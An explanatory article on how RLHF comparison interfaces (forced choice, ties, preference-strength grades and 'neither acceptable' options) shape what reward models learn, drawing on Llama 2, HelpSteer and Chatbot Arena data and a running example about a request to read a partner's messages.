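# Ties, preference strength and "neither acceptable" in comparison interfaces for training AI assistants

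## What a comparison between two answers records

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model, a program that continues text, which its developer has trained further to answer questions helpfully and turn down some requests. Part of that further training relies on comparisons. A rater (often a paid contractor, sometimes a user of the product) sees two answers to the same prompt on a screen called a comparison interface and picks the better one. The comparison is a forced choice if the rater must pick one answer even when both are bad. Some interfaces also let the rater declare a tie, grade how much better the preferred answer is, or reject both.

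### From picks to a trained assistant

The method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes its basic form in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect raters' picks and use them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. Third, the assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

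Raters take no part in that last step. The reward model scores answers that no person has looked at, so a judgment not recorded in the raters' picks is also missing from the later training unless another source supplies it.

Some developers ask raters for a score instead of a pick. But people often find it far easier to express a preference than to assign a calibrated score, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar observe in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026). Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, point out that participants also interpret the points of an absolute scale in different ways, so one person's 4 may be another's 3. *Is It All Relative?*, an article in Perspectives on Psychological Science, reports that comparative ratings have also proved more valid than absolute ones, though its evidence comes from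 judgments of people, such as ratings of employees' job performance, and not of texts.

### A request to read a partner's messages

Suppose a user asks an assistant for help reading a partner's private messages without the partner's consent. Answer A gives full instructions. Answer B gives the same instructions but opens with a mild warning that this could damage trust in the relationship. A rater under forced choice picks B.

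The dataset now holds the prompt, answer B with the label "chosen" and answer A with the label "rejected". Here "rejected" means only that A lost to B, not that the rater found A unacceptable. The entry also doesn't record whether B was acceptable. A rater who thinks that what adults do with each other's phones is their own business, and finds B a considerate reply, produces the same entry as a rater who thinks both answers are appalling and B marginally less so.

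Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative shown. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, a paper on reward models that can recognise unacceptable answers, Rho and Lee (2025) complain that researchers often implicitly treat the chosen answer as desirable, when the data show only that it was preferred to the other one.

### The formula that turns picks into rewards

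The most common reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rank sports teams. It makes the chance of preferring one answer depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(reward of A − reward of B)

The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability. A difference of zero gives 0.5, large positive differences give values near 1, and large negative ones give values near 0.

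Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions under which the Bradley-Terry formula describes human raters. Each answer has a fixed true value. Each rater adds a personal bias to that value and picks whichever answer is then higher. The formula follows if the differences between these biases have a logistic distribution, which is a type of bell-shaped curve. The probability is then a share of raters, so P(B preferred to A) = 0.82 means that 82% of raters would pick B, while the other 18% perhaps find the warning preachy.

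To fit the reward model, developers minimise a ranking loss over all the recorded picks:

loss = −log sigmoid(reward of chosen answer − reward of other answer)

The loss is large when the model scores the pair in the wrong order and shrinks towards zero as the chosen answer's score rises above the other's. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 1.70 if the chosen answer scores 1.5 lower, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 0.20 if the chosen answer scores 1.5 higher.

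Two reward models can differ sharply about the messages example and still fit a rater's pick equally well. Suppose the first gives B a reward of 0.5 and A a reward of −1, while the second gives B −1 and A −2.5. If zero marked the line between acceptable and unacceptable, only B would be acceptable under the first model, and neither answer would be under the second. But B's reward is 1.5 higher than A's in both models, so each predicts that raters will prefer B with probability sigmoid(1.5), or about 0.82, and each has a loss of 0.20 when a rater does.

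Further training on the same pick would not separate them either. At a difference of 1.5, the loss pushes B's reward up and A's down equally (a slope of 0.18 in each direction), so it does not push their average up or down. Because the reward model scores every answer with the same network, training on other examples may still shift both rewards together, but the pick does not determine that shift.

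*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, proves in general that adding the same constant to the rewards of all the answers to a prompt leaves every predicted preference among those answers unchanged. The constant can vary from prompt to prompt, so a reward of 2 for an answer about a partner's phone and a reward of 2 for a pancake recipe need not mean the same thing. The book therefore describes a reward model as "not an absolute measurement device". This property is also convenient because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, the loss requires no absolute reward labels, so nobody has to decide what a reward of 1 stands for.

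Pukdee and colleagues ask what a collection of picks encodes before anyone fits a model to it. Their answer is a probability for each prompt and pair of answers, namely how often one answer beats the other. If 1,000 raters saw answers A and B and 820 chose B, that probability is 0.82 for B. The Bradley-Terry model can reproduce such probabilities exactly only when the odds for each pair reduce to a ratio of two numbers, one belonging to each answer. Otherwise, training settles on the closest approximation the model allows. A poor choice of model can therefore lose something the picks contain, such as preferences that run in a circle. But because the picks encode only these probabilities, no choice of model can restore a verdict on B that the interface never let a rater give.

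### Relative and absolute information

The picks carry relative information, about how two answers compare, but not absolute information, about whether either answer is acceptable. This limitation is much older than language models. Writing on psychological measurement in *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings* (2004), Bockenholt describes it as the one problem that all comparative methods share. A person may judge one item more positively than another, but this does not show that either item is attractive.

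The forced choice also has a long history. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone stated his equation for paired comparisons for the case "when no 'equal' judgments are allowed". He also used the method to measure the relative seriousness of offences, as he recalls in his book *The Measurement of Value*. Such comparisons can place one offence above another on a scale of seriousness, but they don't settle how serious an act must be to deserve punishment, or whether everything on the list is wrong. Any zero on such a scale is a convention. In an article with the same title as the book, Thurstone says that an arbitrary origin must be defined before any numbers can be assigned. Kinnear and colleagues describe current software that returns Bradley-Terry scores with a mean of about zero, so a negative score means that an item is below the average of its set, even if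 the whole set is excellent.

Sun and colleagues argue that the missing zero largely doesn't matter for training an assistant, because a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order to pick out the better ones. Lambert adds that models can learn from a well-labelled comparison even when every answer in it is incorrect. The argument has some force in the messages example. If the assistant sometimes declines the request, and raters have elsewhere preferred refusals to answers like B, the reward model can learn to score a refusal above B. Training will then favour refusing, even though nobody has stated an acceptance threshold.

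That defence works only if one of the answers is a refusal. Rho and Lee examine a common procedure, best-of-N sampling, in which the assistant writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward. If all N explain how to read the partner's messages, the system returns the politest explanation, because a ranking has a top answer even when every answer is bad. In their experiments, the number of returned answers that fell below the minimum standard more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32, presumably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad answer that scores well by mistake. A system that could distinguish the best available answer from an acceptable one could decline the request or pass it to a person.

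### What the three additions would record

A tie means the rater judges neither answer better than the other. Preference strength is the rater's grade of how much better the chosen answer is, such as "slightly better". A rejection of both means the rater finds neither answer acceptable, whatever the label on the button. The table shows how five raters with different views of the messages example would each respond if the interface added one of these options to a forced choice. It assumes that raters use each option for its stated purpose.

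| The rater's view | Forced choice | With a tie option | With preference strength | With rejection of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping is fine, and the warning is a clear improvement | B | B | B, much better | B |
| Helping is wrong, and the warning makes it much less bad | B | B | B, much better | Neither |
| Helping is fine, and the warning changes nothing | A or B, arbitrarily | Tie | A or B, slightly better | A or B, arbitrarily |
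| Helping is wrong, and the warning changes nothing | A or B, arbitrarily | Tie | A or B, slightly better | Neither |
| Helping is fine, but the instructions in both answers do not work | A or B, arbitrarily | Tie | A or B, slightly better | Neither |

A tie option spares raters from choosing arbitrarily between equivalent answers, which can harm training. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a question with two correct answers, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography". The training procedure treated one as chosen and the other as rejected, with rewards of 7.719 and 7.469, and used a loss that favored widening that gap. Since the answers were equal in quality, the reward model could widen it only by relying on differences in phrasing. An automatic procedure formed this pair, and the paper uses it to illustrate a weakness in a rival method, so the example shows how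 the harm arises but not how common it is. A human rater who has to choose between two equivalent answers produces the same kind of entry, which a tie would prevent. But a tie, like a pick, records only how the answers compare, so a rater who finds both harmless and a rater who finds both equally wrong give the same response.

Preference strength is also relative. "Much better" describes the gap between two answers, which can be large even when both are well below any decent standard. In the table, the first two raters give the same grade, although one of them would never want the assistant to send either answer.

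Only the last column distinguishes the first rater from the second, and the third from the fourth. A rater who rejects both answers is comparing them with something outside the pair, the rater's own acceptance threshold. Rho and Lee model this formally by treating "none of these" as an outside option, an additional alternative with its own value. But if the rejection replaces the pick, the ranking is lost. The second rater thought B much less bad than A and the fourth saw no difference, yet both would be recorded as "neither". To record both the ranking and whether the answers are acceptable, an interface has to ask for both.

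### Unacceptable because wrong, unacceptable because useless

The fourth and fifth raters give the same response in every column but disagree on the most important question, which is whether to help someone read a partner's messages. The fourth objects to helping, while the fifth rejects the answers only because the steps fail. Raters can choose "neither is acceptable" for moral reasons or because the answers are poor, and a rejection without an explanation doesn't show which reason they had.

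Discussions of acceptability in this literature often focus on quality. When Rho and Lee explain why a system should recognise that none of its candidates is good enough, they describe a customer-service chatbot whose least bad reply complies with company policy but does not help the customer. They likewise explain that the threshold varies because a factual question demands precision, while a creative prompt tolerates small errors. Unlike the chatbot's harmless but useless reply, Answer A in the messages example may be entirely useful, and that is part of what is wrong with it.

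The two complaints also call for opposite corrections. If raters reject both answers because the assistant should not help with the request, it should learn to decline, but if they reject both because the instructions do not work, the obvious lesson is to give instructions that do.

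## Choosing and wording the response options

The buttons and instructions determine which of these differences a rater can record. Developers have chosen quite different buttons, often for reasons that had little to do with acceptability.

Some interfaces allow ties. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's comparisons of one- to two-second video clips, and let those people declare a tie or click "can't tell". For WebGPT, a model that answers questions by searching the web, OpenAI used a five-point scale with "Equally good" in the middle (*WebGPT*, 2021). An earlier OpenAI project on summaries of Reddit posts instead asked raters to mark on a nine-point scale how sure they were that one summary was better (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020).

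In other interfaces, the rater must pick an answer and grade how strongly they prefer it. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues gave Anthropic's raters a row of buttons running from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B. For its Llama 2 assistant, released in 2023, Meta asked raters to choose an answer and then assign their preference one of four grades. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a revised version for Llama 3.

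Options for rejecting both responses are rarer. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) offered raters the option "Neither response is valid" in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a public dataset from Nvidia. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote on the answers, has a "Both are bad" button.

| Interface | Options for the comparison | Tie allowed? | Can raters reject both? | Acceptability asked separately? |
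|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Left clip, right clip, "tie", "can't tell" | Yes | No | No |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Nine-point scale of confidence that one summary is better | Yes, as indifference | No | No, though separate tasks collected quality scores from 1 to 7 |
| *WebGPT* | "A much better", "A better", "Equally good", "B better", "B much better" | Yes | No | Only for the question, through a flag that OpenAI later removed |
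| Bai and colleagues | Row of buttons graded from A to B, with a small A and a small B in the middle | No, raters use the middle buttons | No | No |
| Llama 2 | A or B, then "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure" | No | No | Yes, in the safety data: one safe, both safe or both unsafe |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | A or B, then "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better" | No | No | No, but raters can improve the chosen answer |
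| Wang and colleagues | "Much better", "better" or "slightly better" for either response, or "Neither response is valid" | No | Yes | No, but raters first score each answer on five-point scales such as helpfulness |
| Chatbot Arena | "A is better", "B is better", "Tie", "Both are bad" | Yes | Yes | No |

Current commercial assistants are missing from the table partly because their developers publish less. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed three years of documentation for six model families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini. The documents mostly described the format of raters' judgments, but those for recent models did not disclose how the developers collected human feedback. Outsiders therefore often can't check whether today's raters can reject both answers.

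### Doubt and small differences

Raters can use Llama 2's lowest grade, "negligibly better / unsure", both when two answers are nearly the same and when they can't tell which is better. A rater might choose it for two answers that differ by a comma, or for two explanations of a drug interaction without knowing which is right, although one of them could put a patient in hospital. The recorded grade doesn't show whether the difference between the answers is trivial or enormous.

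For Llama 3, Meta dropped "unsure" and called the lowest grade "marginally better". The new label is clearer, but a rater who can't judge the drug question still has to choose one of the four grades, none of which fits.

The nine-point scale in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* measures confidence, which is also different from the size of a preference. A rater can be certain that one summary is better because it corrects a single misspelling. That rater should choose the most extreme response on OpenAI's scale but the weakest grade on Meta's.

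Confidence does have the practical advantage that researchers can check it. In the summary project, researchers calculated how high each rater's stated confidence had to be before that rater's labels would agree with the researchers' own 80% of the time. Because each rater had a separate threshold, one person's 7 did not have to mean the same as another's. "Much better" is much harder to check in this way because nobody has an independent measure of how much better an answer is.

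### Equally good, equally bad, impossible to judge

Besides pairs that are equally good or equally bad, a tie button can collect pairs that the rater can't judge. Christiano and colleagues gave those pairs a button of their own. Their instructions reserved "tie" for clips that looked about the same and "can't tell" for clips that were confusing or hard to evaluate, and asked raters to keep "can't tell" to a minimum. (In training, a tie counted as an even split, while "can't tell" dropped out of the data.)

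In one of their tasks, the robot had to keep a pendulum upright. The instructions warned raters to expect many ties in which the pendulum had fallen, and many "can't tells" in which it was off the screen. So a tie often meant both clips showed a failure, but the same button also covered two clips in which the pendulum stayed up.

WebGPT's label "Equally good" is awkward when two answers are equally useless, because the rater has to either call them good or look for a difference. Rewording the button as "Equally good or equally bad" would fix this, but recording which one the rater meant would require two separate buttons.

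Bai and colleagues gave raters no tie button. Their detailed instructions were to click the small A or small B when two answers were equally helpful or unhelpful, "especially if both have serious problems". The stated purpose was to avoid teaching the assistant bad behaviour. Anthropic then left the weakest preferences out of its dataset. Raters could therefore stop a pair of bad answers from influencing the assistant, but the dataset kept no record of their objection.

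For its data on harm, Anthropic reversed the question. Raters tried to provoke the assistant into behaving badly and then picked the more harmful of two answers. This separates harm from usefulness, but the judgment is still relative, so a rater who receives two polite refusals has to rate one of them as more harmful, even if only slightly.

### The case for refusing ties

Wang and colleagues left out a tie option because they wanted raters to commit to a choice and look harder for small differences. They cite survey research by McCarty and Shrum, who found that forced-choice rankings of personal values produced more differentiated answers than ratings did.

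Their own data offer some support. In 45.5% of the pairs where raters had already given both answers the same helpfulness score, they still showed a consistent preference for one. A tie button might have hidden some of those preferences. However, some raters who had to pick a winner wrote in their explanations that the two answers were equal.

The instructions for close cases also matter. Wang and colleagues told raters to prefer the shorter of two answers that were otherwise tied. Under this rule, a rater in the messages example who thinks the warning makes no difference would have to choose A, which is the same answer without the warning. The dataset would then record that the rater slightly prefers to leave the warning out, when the rater has no such preference.

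### What "bad" and "valid" mean

Chatbot Arena's "Both are bad" button doesn't distinguish unhelpful answers from harmful ones. If the question is how to read a partner's messages without permission, a visitor could click it because the answers fail to explain how, or because they explain it well.

Under the guidelines in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters should choose "Neither response is valid" only for "egregious issues", when neither answer follows the instructions or gives a correct answer. In the guidelines' example, the question is what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. One answer gives 8 pm and the other 10 pm, but the correct time is 4 or 5 the next morning.

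If both answers do what the prompt asked without a critical error, raters must state a preference. Read literally, this rule means they can't reject both answers on moral grounds in the messages example. Both answers follow the user's instructions, and if the steps work, both are "valid", so a rater who finds them appalling would still have to pick one. Rejections in this dataset would therefore mostly reflect failures of competence, regardless of how the button is labelled.

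Before reading the answers, WebGPT's raters could flag a question that did not make sense or should not be answered. This flag combines the same two complaints, but about the question. Flagging a question also ended the comparison, so a rater who flagged the request about the partner's messages could not then say that an answer declining to help was fine.

The instructions must also specify whose standard raters should apply. Meta's safety label for Llama 2 referred to Meta's guidelines, under which detailed bomb-making instructions could be helpful but were unsafe. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues largely let raters use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. Suppose a rater disapproves of reading a partner's messages, but the company's guidelines permit it. The rater should mark the answers as safe on an interface like Meta's and as harmful on one like Anthropic's. Either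 standard is reasonable, but pooling responses collected under both would mix people's moral views with their readings of a company's rules.

### How an exit changes the other responses

Adding a way out of the comparison also affects how raters use the other buttons. Survey researchers have long argued about a similar option, "no opinion", which its defenders hoped would catch people who would otherwise invent an answer. In 2002 Jon Krosnick and colleagues concluded from nine experiments in three household surveys that the option may instead invite people to skip the work of forming a view they could have reported. It was most popular with less educated respondents, with people who put little effort into the survey, and on questions that came late in it. Leaving it out did not lower the quality of the answers, which the researchers judged partly by whether people answered consistently over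 time.

WebGPT's question flag looks like a case of this. A comparison took about ten minutes on average, because raters had to read both answers with their references and annotate individual claims. Flagging the question let them skip this work. Towards the end of the project, OpenAI removed the flags because it thought raters were overusing them. These contractors earned an hourly wage, so flagging saved them effort but didn't raise their pay. The temptation could be greater for workers paid per task, such as the Mechanical Turk crowdworkers who supplied about 80% of Anthropic's 2022 data.

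The analogy with "no opinion" is imperfect, because a rater who clicks "neither is acceptable" may have a very definite opinion. But if rejecting both answers is quicker than comparing them, a rater who just wants to move on may click it too, and the recorded response will be the same.

In consumer experiments reported in 2003, Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson compared people who had to choose a product with people who could also choose nothing. Allowing people to choose nothing disproportionately reduced choices of the products people tend to pick when they are unsure of their preferences, such as a compromise between two extremes or a product that is average in every respect. Forcing a choice had therefore made these products look more popular than they were among people willing to choose.

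An invented example shows how this could alter preference data. Suppose that 82 of 100 raters pick answer B, with its warning, and 18 pick A. The interface then adds a "neither is acceptable" button, and 40 of the raters who had picked B choose it instead. B now has 42 picks to A's 18, so its share falls from 82% to 70%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between the two rewards shrinks from about 1.5 to 0.85. It shrinks even though no rater has changed their mind about which answer is better, because the raters who objected most to both answers are no longer counted in the comparison.

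Neither line of research concerned judgments of AI answers, and a cautious answer may not attract unsure raters the way a compromise product attracts unsure consumers. But the arithmetic holds whenever the raters who leave differ from those who stay.

### Asking two questions

Marketing researchers have a remedy called dual response, which Jeff Brazell and colleagues examined in 2006. Respondents first choose among the available products as if they had to buy one, then answer again with the option of buying nothing. The first answer preserves the ranking that a plain "none" would lose, so the method is most useful when many people choose "none".

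In the invented example, all 100 raters would first pick an answer, so the split would remain 82 to 18. The 40 objections would appear in the responses to the second question, "is it acceptable?". Rejecting both answers would no longer save effort, because the rater would already have compared them.

Llama 2's safety comparisons used nearly this design. Raters chose an answer, graded how strongly they preferred it, and recorded whether both answers, only one, or neither was safe. Both answers were unsafe in 35% of the safety comparisons, and without the extra label those comparisons would have looked like any others.

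A designer still has to decide which answer the second question is about. A shopper who won't buy their favourite product presumably won't buy the others, so one question about the favourite is enough. For AI answers, one question may not be enough. If the first question asks which answer is more helpful, a rater may pick the instructions for reading the partner's messages over a refusal, and still think that only the refusal is acceptable. Meta excluded safety comparisons in which the chosen answer was unsafe and the other safe, because it believed people would also prefer safer answers. Asking about each answer separately lets designers check that assumption.

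Some developers ask the separate questions first. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, gave each answer a quality score from 1 to 7 and some descriptive labels before ranking all the answers. Wang and colleagues used the same order. Scoring first makes raters consider each answer by itself, but may influence the comparison that follows. In Wang and colleagues' data, preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness scores. This could mean that both questions captured the same judgment, or that raters wanted their preferences to match the scores they had already given.

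A quality score also doesn't show where acceptability begins. The scale in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* defines 1 as terrible, 4 as okay with plenty of room for improvement and 7 as excellent, but it doesn't mark the lowest score at which a summary is good enough to use. OpenAI came closer to marking that threshold in a shorter set of instructions for WebGPT, which covered cases where a rater saw only one answer. These instructions defined "very bad" overall usefulness as worse than no answer, and "bad" as about as helpful as no answer.

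A user can go without an answer, so this scale has a meaningful zero. But it measures only usefulness, so working instructions for reading a partner's messages would score well on it.

### What the second question costs

A second question adds proportionally more time when the comparison itself is quick. Christiano and colleagues' raters needed 3 to 5 seconds for an average pair of clips, so a second question that took 5 seconds would at least double the time. The same question would add less than 1% to WebGPT's ten-minute comparisons. Comparing two written answers probably falls between the two. Raters will already have read both answers when they reach the second question, but a hard moral case may still take them longer than 5 seconds.

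A developer can also ask raters the extra question in only some comparisons. For most of the WebGPT project, OpenAI required the full procedure in 10% of comparisons and made everything except the final rating optional in the rest. Suppose a developer asked about acceptability in a random tenth of about 21,500 comparisons, the size of WebGPT's dataset. The roughly 2,150 responses would be enough to estimate the share of comparisons with two unacceptable answers to within about two percentage points, if the judgments were independent. They would be much less adequate for training a model to recognise unacceptable answers, because that requires examples from many kinds of request.

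### Letting raters improve the answer

Raters who dislike both answers could instead supply a better one. After choosing and grading an answer, Llama 3's raters could edit it or give the model feedback and have it try again. Some comparisons therefore contain three ranked answers, with the edited version first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. Anthropic gave some of its raters a similar option in 2022, but when they used it, the dataset kept only the comparison between the edited answer and the original.

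In the messages example, a rater could turn answer B into a refusal that suggests talking to the partner. The refusal then enters the dataset as an actual text ranked above both sets of instructions, which is valuable if neither original answer declined. But a rater who only corrects B's punctuation also produces an edited answer that ranks first, even though it still explains how to read the messages.

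A newer design records more precisely what a rater objects to. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters highlight passages in an answer, which is then revised one passage at a time. Each revision forms a preference pair with the version before it, so one answer can yield several pairs. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on such pairs, even those that differed by a single revision worked better than ordinary A/B preferences. They call the extra effort for raters "negligible".

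Highlighting could help separate the two complaints in the messages example. A rater who marks one faulty step probably objects to its quality, while a rater who marks the whole set of instructions may object to giving them at all. But the second rater might instead think every step is faulty, so raters would still need to give a reason for each highlight. The experiment tested whether the feedback produced a better assistant, not whether highlights reveal moral objections.

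### Sample wording for the messages example

The form below is an invented example. It begins with a forced choice, has different buttons for doubt and for small differences, and asks about each answer separately.

| Step | Question | Options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which answer is better? Pick one even if you would accept neither. | A; B |
| 2 | How much better is it? | Much better; slightly better; no real difference; I can't tell |
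| 3 | Should the assistant send answer A? | Yes; no, it would be wrong to give this help; no, the answer is not good enough; no, for both reasons; I can't tell |
| 4 | Should the assistant send answer B? | The same five options |

The instructions might read:

> In steps 3 and 4, judge each answer as if you had not seen the other one. Go by your own view of right and wrong, even if you think the company's rules differ. An answer can be useful and still be wrong to send. If the steps for reading the partner's messages would work but you object to giving them, choose "it would be wrong to give this help". If you have no moral objection but the steps would fail, choose "the answer is not good enough". You can accept an answer you would have written differently.

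This form would distinguish all five raters from the earlier table. The first two would both call B much better, but only the second would say that neither answer should be sent. The other three would choose "no real difference" at step 2, but one would then accept both answers, one would object to giving the help, and one would say that the instructions are not good enough. Their picks at step 1 would still be arbitrary, but their answers at step 2 would show this, so a developer could treat the picks as ties.

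The form takes four clicks, compared with one for a plain forced choice. A "no" takes a single click, just like a "yes", because the "no" button includes the reason. If the form asked for a reason only after a "no", approving would be quicker than rejecting, and a hurried rater would have an incentive to approve.

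## How often raters use the options, and how that changes

Chatbot Arena, which has published its votes, lets visitors call a tie or mark both answers as bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,795,852 votes that visitors cast there between May 2023 and August 2024, before learning which models they had compared. "Both are bad" made up 17.0% of the votes and ties 18.7%, so visitors named a winner in only about 64% of votes. Under forced choice, they would have had to name one in the other 36% as well.

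The rejection rate depended on the models. Among models whose versions never changed, Chen and colleagues found that visitors rejected both answers in 23.2% of comparisons between two models that anyone can download, but in 13.0% of comparisons between two dated versions from OpenAI or Anthropic. Even on easy English questions, visitors rejected both answers in 14.7% of comparisons.

A later release covers Search Arena, a tab on the same website for models that can search the web. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports 12,652 votes collected there between 18 March and 8 May 2025. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) studies a first batch of about 7,000 comparisons. In the 5,103 comparisons with only one question and one pair of answers, 20.5% of the votes were ties and 11.4% were "both are bad".

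The fall from 17.0% to 11.4% could mean that the models of 2025 satisfied more people, but it could also be because visitors to the search tab asked different questions and saw answers with sources attached. The restriction to single questions probably didn't cause the fall, since the share for single questions on the older site was 17.2%.

### Rejections that never reach the dataset

The figures for paid raters are much less informative. Nvidia's raters could choose "Neither response is valid" in HelpSteer2-Preference, but Wang and colleagues don't report how often they did. They report only that fewer than 10% of comparisons had fewer than three usable judgments because raters had skipped the task or rejected both answers. That figure combines skips with rejections, and the share of comparisons in which a rater rejected both answers could be higher than 10%. Each comparison went to three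 to five raters, so two out of five could reject both answers and still leave three usable judgments.

Nvidia's next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, kept the same options and grew to 40,476 comparisons. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) removed a comparison if even one rater chose "Neither response is valid". The published data therefore contain no rejected pairs, and nobody outside the project can count them.

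A rule that discards any pair with at least one rejection can remove a lot of data even when rejections are rare. If each rater independently had a 5% chance of rejecting a pair, the rule would discard about 14% of pairs with three raters and about 23% with five. Real raters would tend to reject the same bad pairs, so the loss would be smaller, but the discarded comparisons would also be the most informative about what raters consider unacceptable.

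Ties are just as hard to count here, because neither dataset allowed them. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar grades for each pair and rounded to the nearest whole number. The result was zero for 22% of pairs. A zero typically meant that two raters slightly preferred one answer and the third slightly preferred the other, which is not the same as all three seeing no difference.

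### What the strength grades depend on

By the same averages, one answer in HelpSteer2-Preference was "slightly better" in about 33% of pairs and "better" or "much better" in about 45%. The distribution peaks at zero and falls on both sides.

Most of HelpSteer3-Preference looks different. In three of its four parts the grades have two peaks, near "better" for one answer and "better" for the other, with fewer pairs in between. Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons. Scale AI, the company that managed the raters for those parts, may have trained them to commit to stronger judgments. Or the prompts may have been harder, so that the models' answers differed more. (ShareGPT and WildChat, in the table below, are collections of real conversations with chatbots. WildChat is larger and more recent.)

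| Part of the data | Company managing the raters | Source of prompts | Where the grades peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Near zero |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, general and science | Scale AI | WildChat | Near "better", on both sides |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Near "better", on both sides |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, languages other than English | Translated | ShareGPT | Near zero |

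Neither reason explains every row. Scale AI also managed the raters for HelpSteer2-Preference, where the grades cluster around zero. The code prompts came from the older collection but still drew strong grades. Perhaps Scale AI changed how it trained raters between the projects, or perhaps code pairs more often contain one response that works and one that plainly fails. A developer who pools grades from several suppliers can't assume that "better" means the same thing to all their raters.

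The published grades also look more consistent than the raters were. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. It was 0.489 for the original grades in HelpSteer2-Preference, and rose to 0.878 after they excluded outlying grades, pairs with wide disagreement and pairs whose grades averaged zero.

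### Llama 2: weaker preferences, many unsafe pairs

How often raters choose each strength grade can also change within a single project. Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches, with later batches using answers from newer versions of the assistant. Over time, raters chose "negligibly better / unsure" much more often and "significantly better" less often. Meta attributed this to improvements in the assistant, which left raters choosing between two equally good answers.

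That is plausible, but the grades alone don't establish it. Two answers can become more alike without becoming good, and raters may have become less willing to state a strong preference. The rate of weak grades also depends on which answers a developer pairs. A developer who always shows raters two attempts by the same model will collect more weak grades than one who pairs a new model with an old one, even if the raters and prompts are identical.

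Llama 2's safety data are more informative because raters labelled safety separately:

| Label | Share of safety comparisons |
|---|---|
| Both answers safe | 47% |
| Both answers unsafe | 35% |
| Only the preferred answer safe | 18% |

In 35% of the safety comparisons, both answers were unsafe by Meta's standard, so a rejection of both could have applied, but the interface still made raters choose one. In another 47%, both answers were safe. The rater's choice alone would not have shown which of these two cases applied, and together they made up 82% of the safety comparisons.

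These shares don't carry over to ordinary use. Meta asked its raters to write prompts that might provoke unsafe answers, so unsafe pairs were bound to be common. Meta also excluded comparisons in which the rater preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, so the percentages leave those out. The labels followed Meta's guidelines, so some raters who marked both answers as unsafe might personally have found one of them acceptable.

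### The same models, judged more harshly

Chen and colleagues' study is the most detailed evidence on how the use of a rejection button changes over time. Users often complain that an AI assistant has got worse, and the researchers set out to distinguish whether the company had changed the model, the people judging it had changed, or both.

The researchers kept only votes on pairs of models with fixed versions. Some were dated releases that a company promises not to alter, such as the 13 June 2023 version of GPT-4, and others were downloadable models whose weights (the numbers that training produces) never change. They dropped any model name that a company could switch to a newer model without notice. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs.

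They then compared votes on each pair with earlier votes on that same pair, using a simple equation:

chance of "both are bad" = a constant for the pair + monthly change × months since May 2023

The constant accounts for how good the two models are, so the monthly change reflects only changes in verdicts on the same two models. The monthly change was 1.71 percentage points (standard error 0.18), on an average of 17.1%. For 2024 alone, it was 1.91 points.

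The pattern is visible in the raw votes. Fourteen pairs of models received at least 50 votes in both May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. "Both are bad" became more common in all fourteen, and its overall share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. One pair was Claude 2.0 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4, both among the strongest models available when visitors first compared them.

Across the whole site, however, the share barely moved, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. The models improved a great deal over that period. Based on the site's ratings, an average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average model from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Better answers pushed rejections down while harsher verdicts pushed them up, and the two effects roughly cancelled out, so neither is visible in the overall rate.

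### Did the ranking change too?

The additional rejections replaced votes for a winner, which fell by 1.62 points a month while ties stayed about level.

Visitors who still picked a winner chose much as they had before. When the two models' ratings clearly differed, the stronger model won about two-thirds of the decisive votes, and that share showed no trend in 2024. Given the margin of error, the share could have changed by up to 1.9 points in either direction from January to August, while rejections of the same pairs rose by about 14 points.

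The results for 2023 are less consistent. In the early months, when there were few votes on a small set of models, the stronger model's share fell as much as 9.4 points below its starting level. From December onwards it stayed 4 to 6 points below that level. The evidence for a stable ranking therefore comes from 2024, though that year supplied 92% of the votes.

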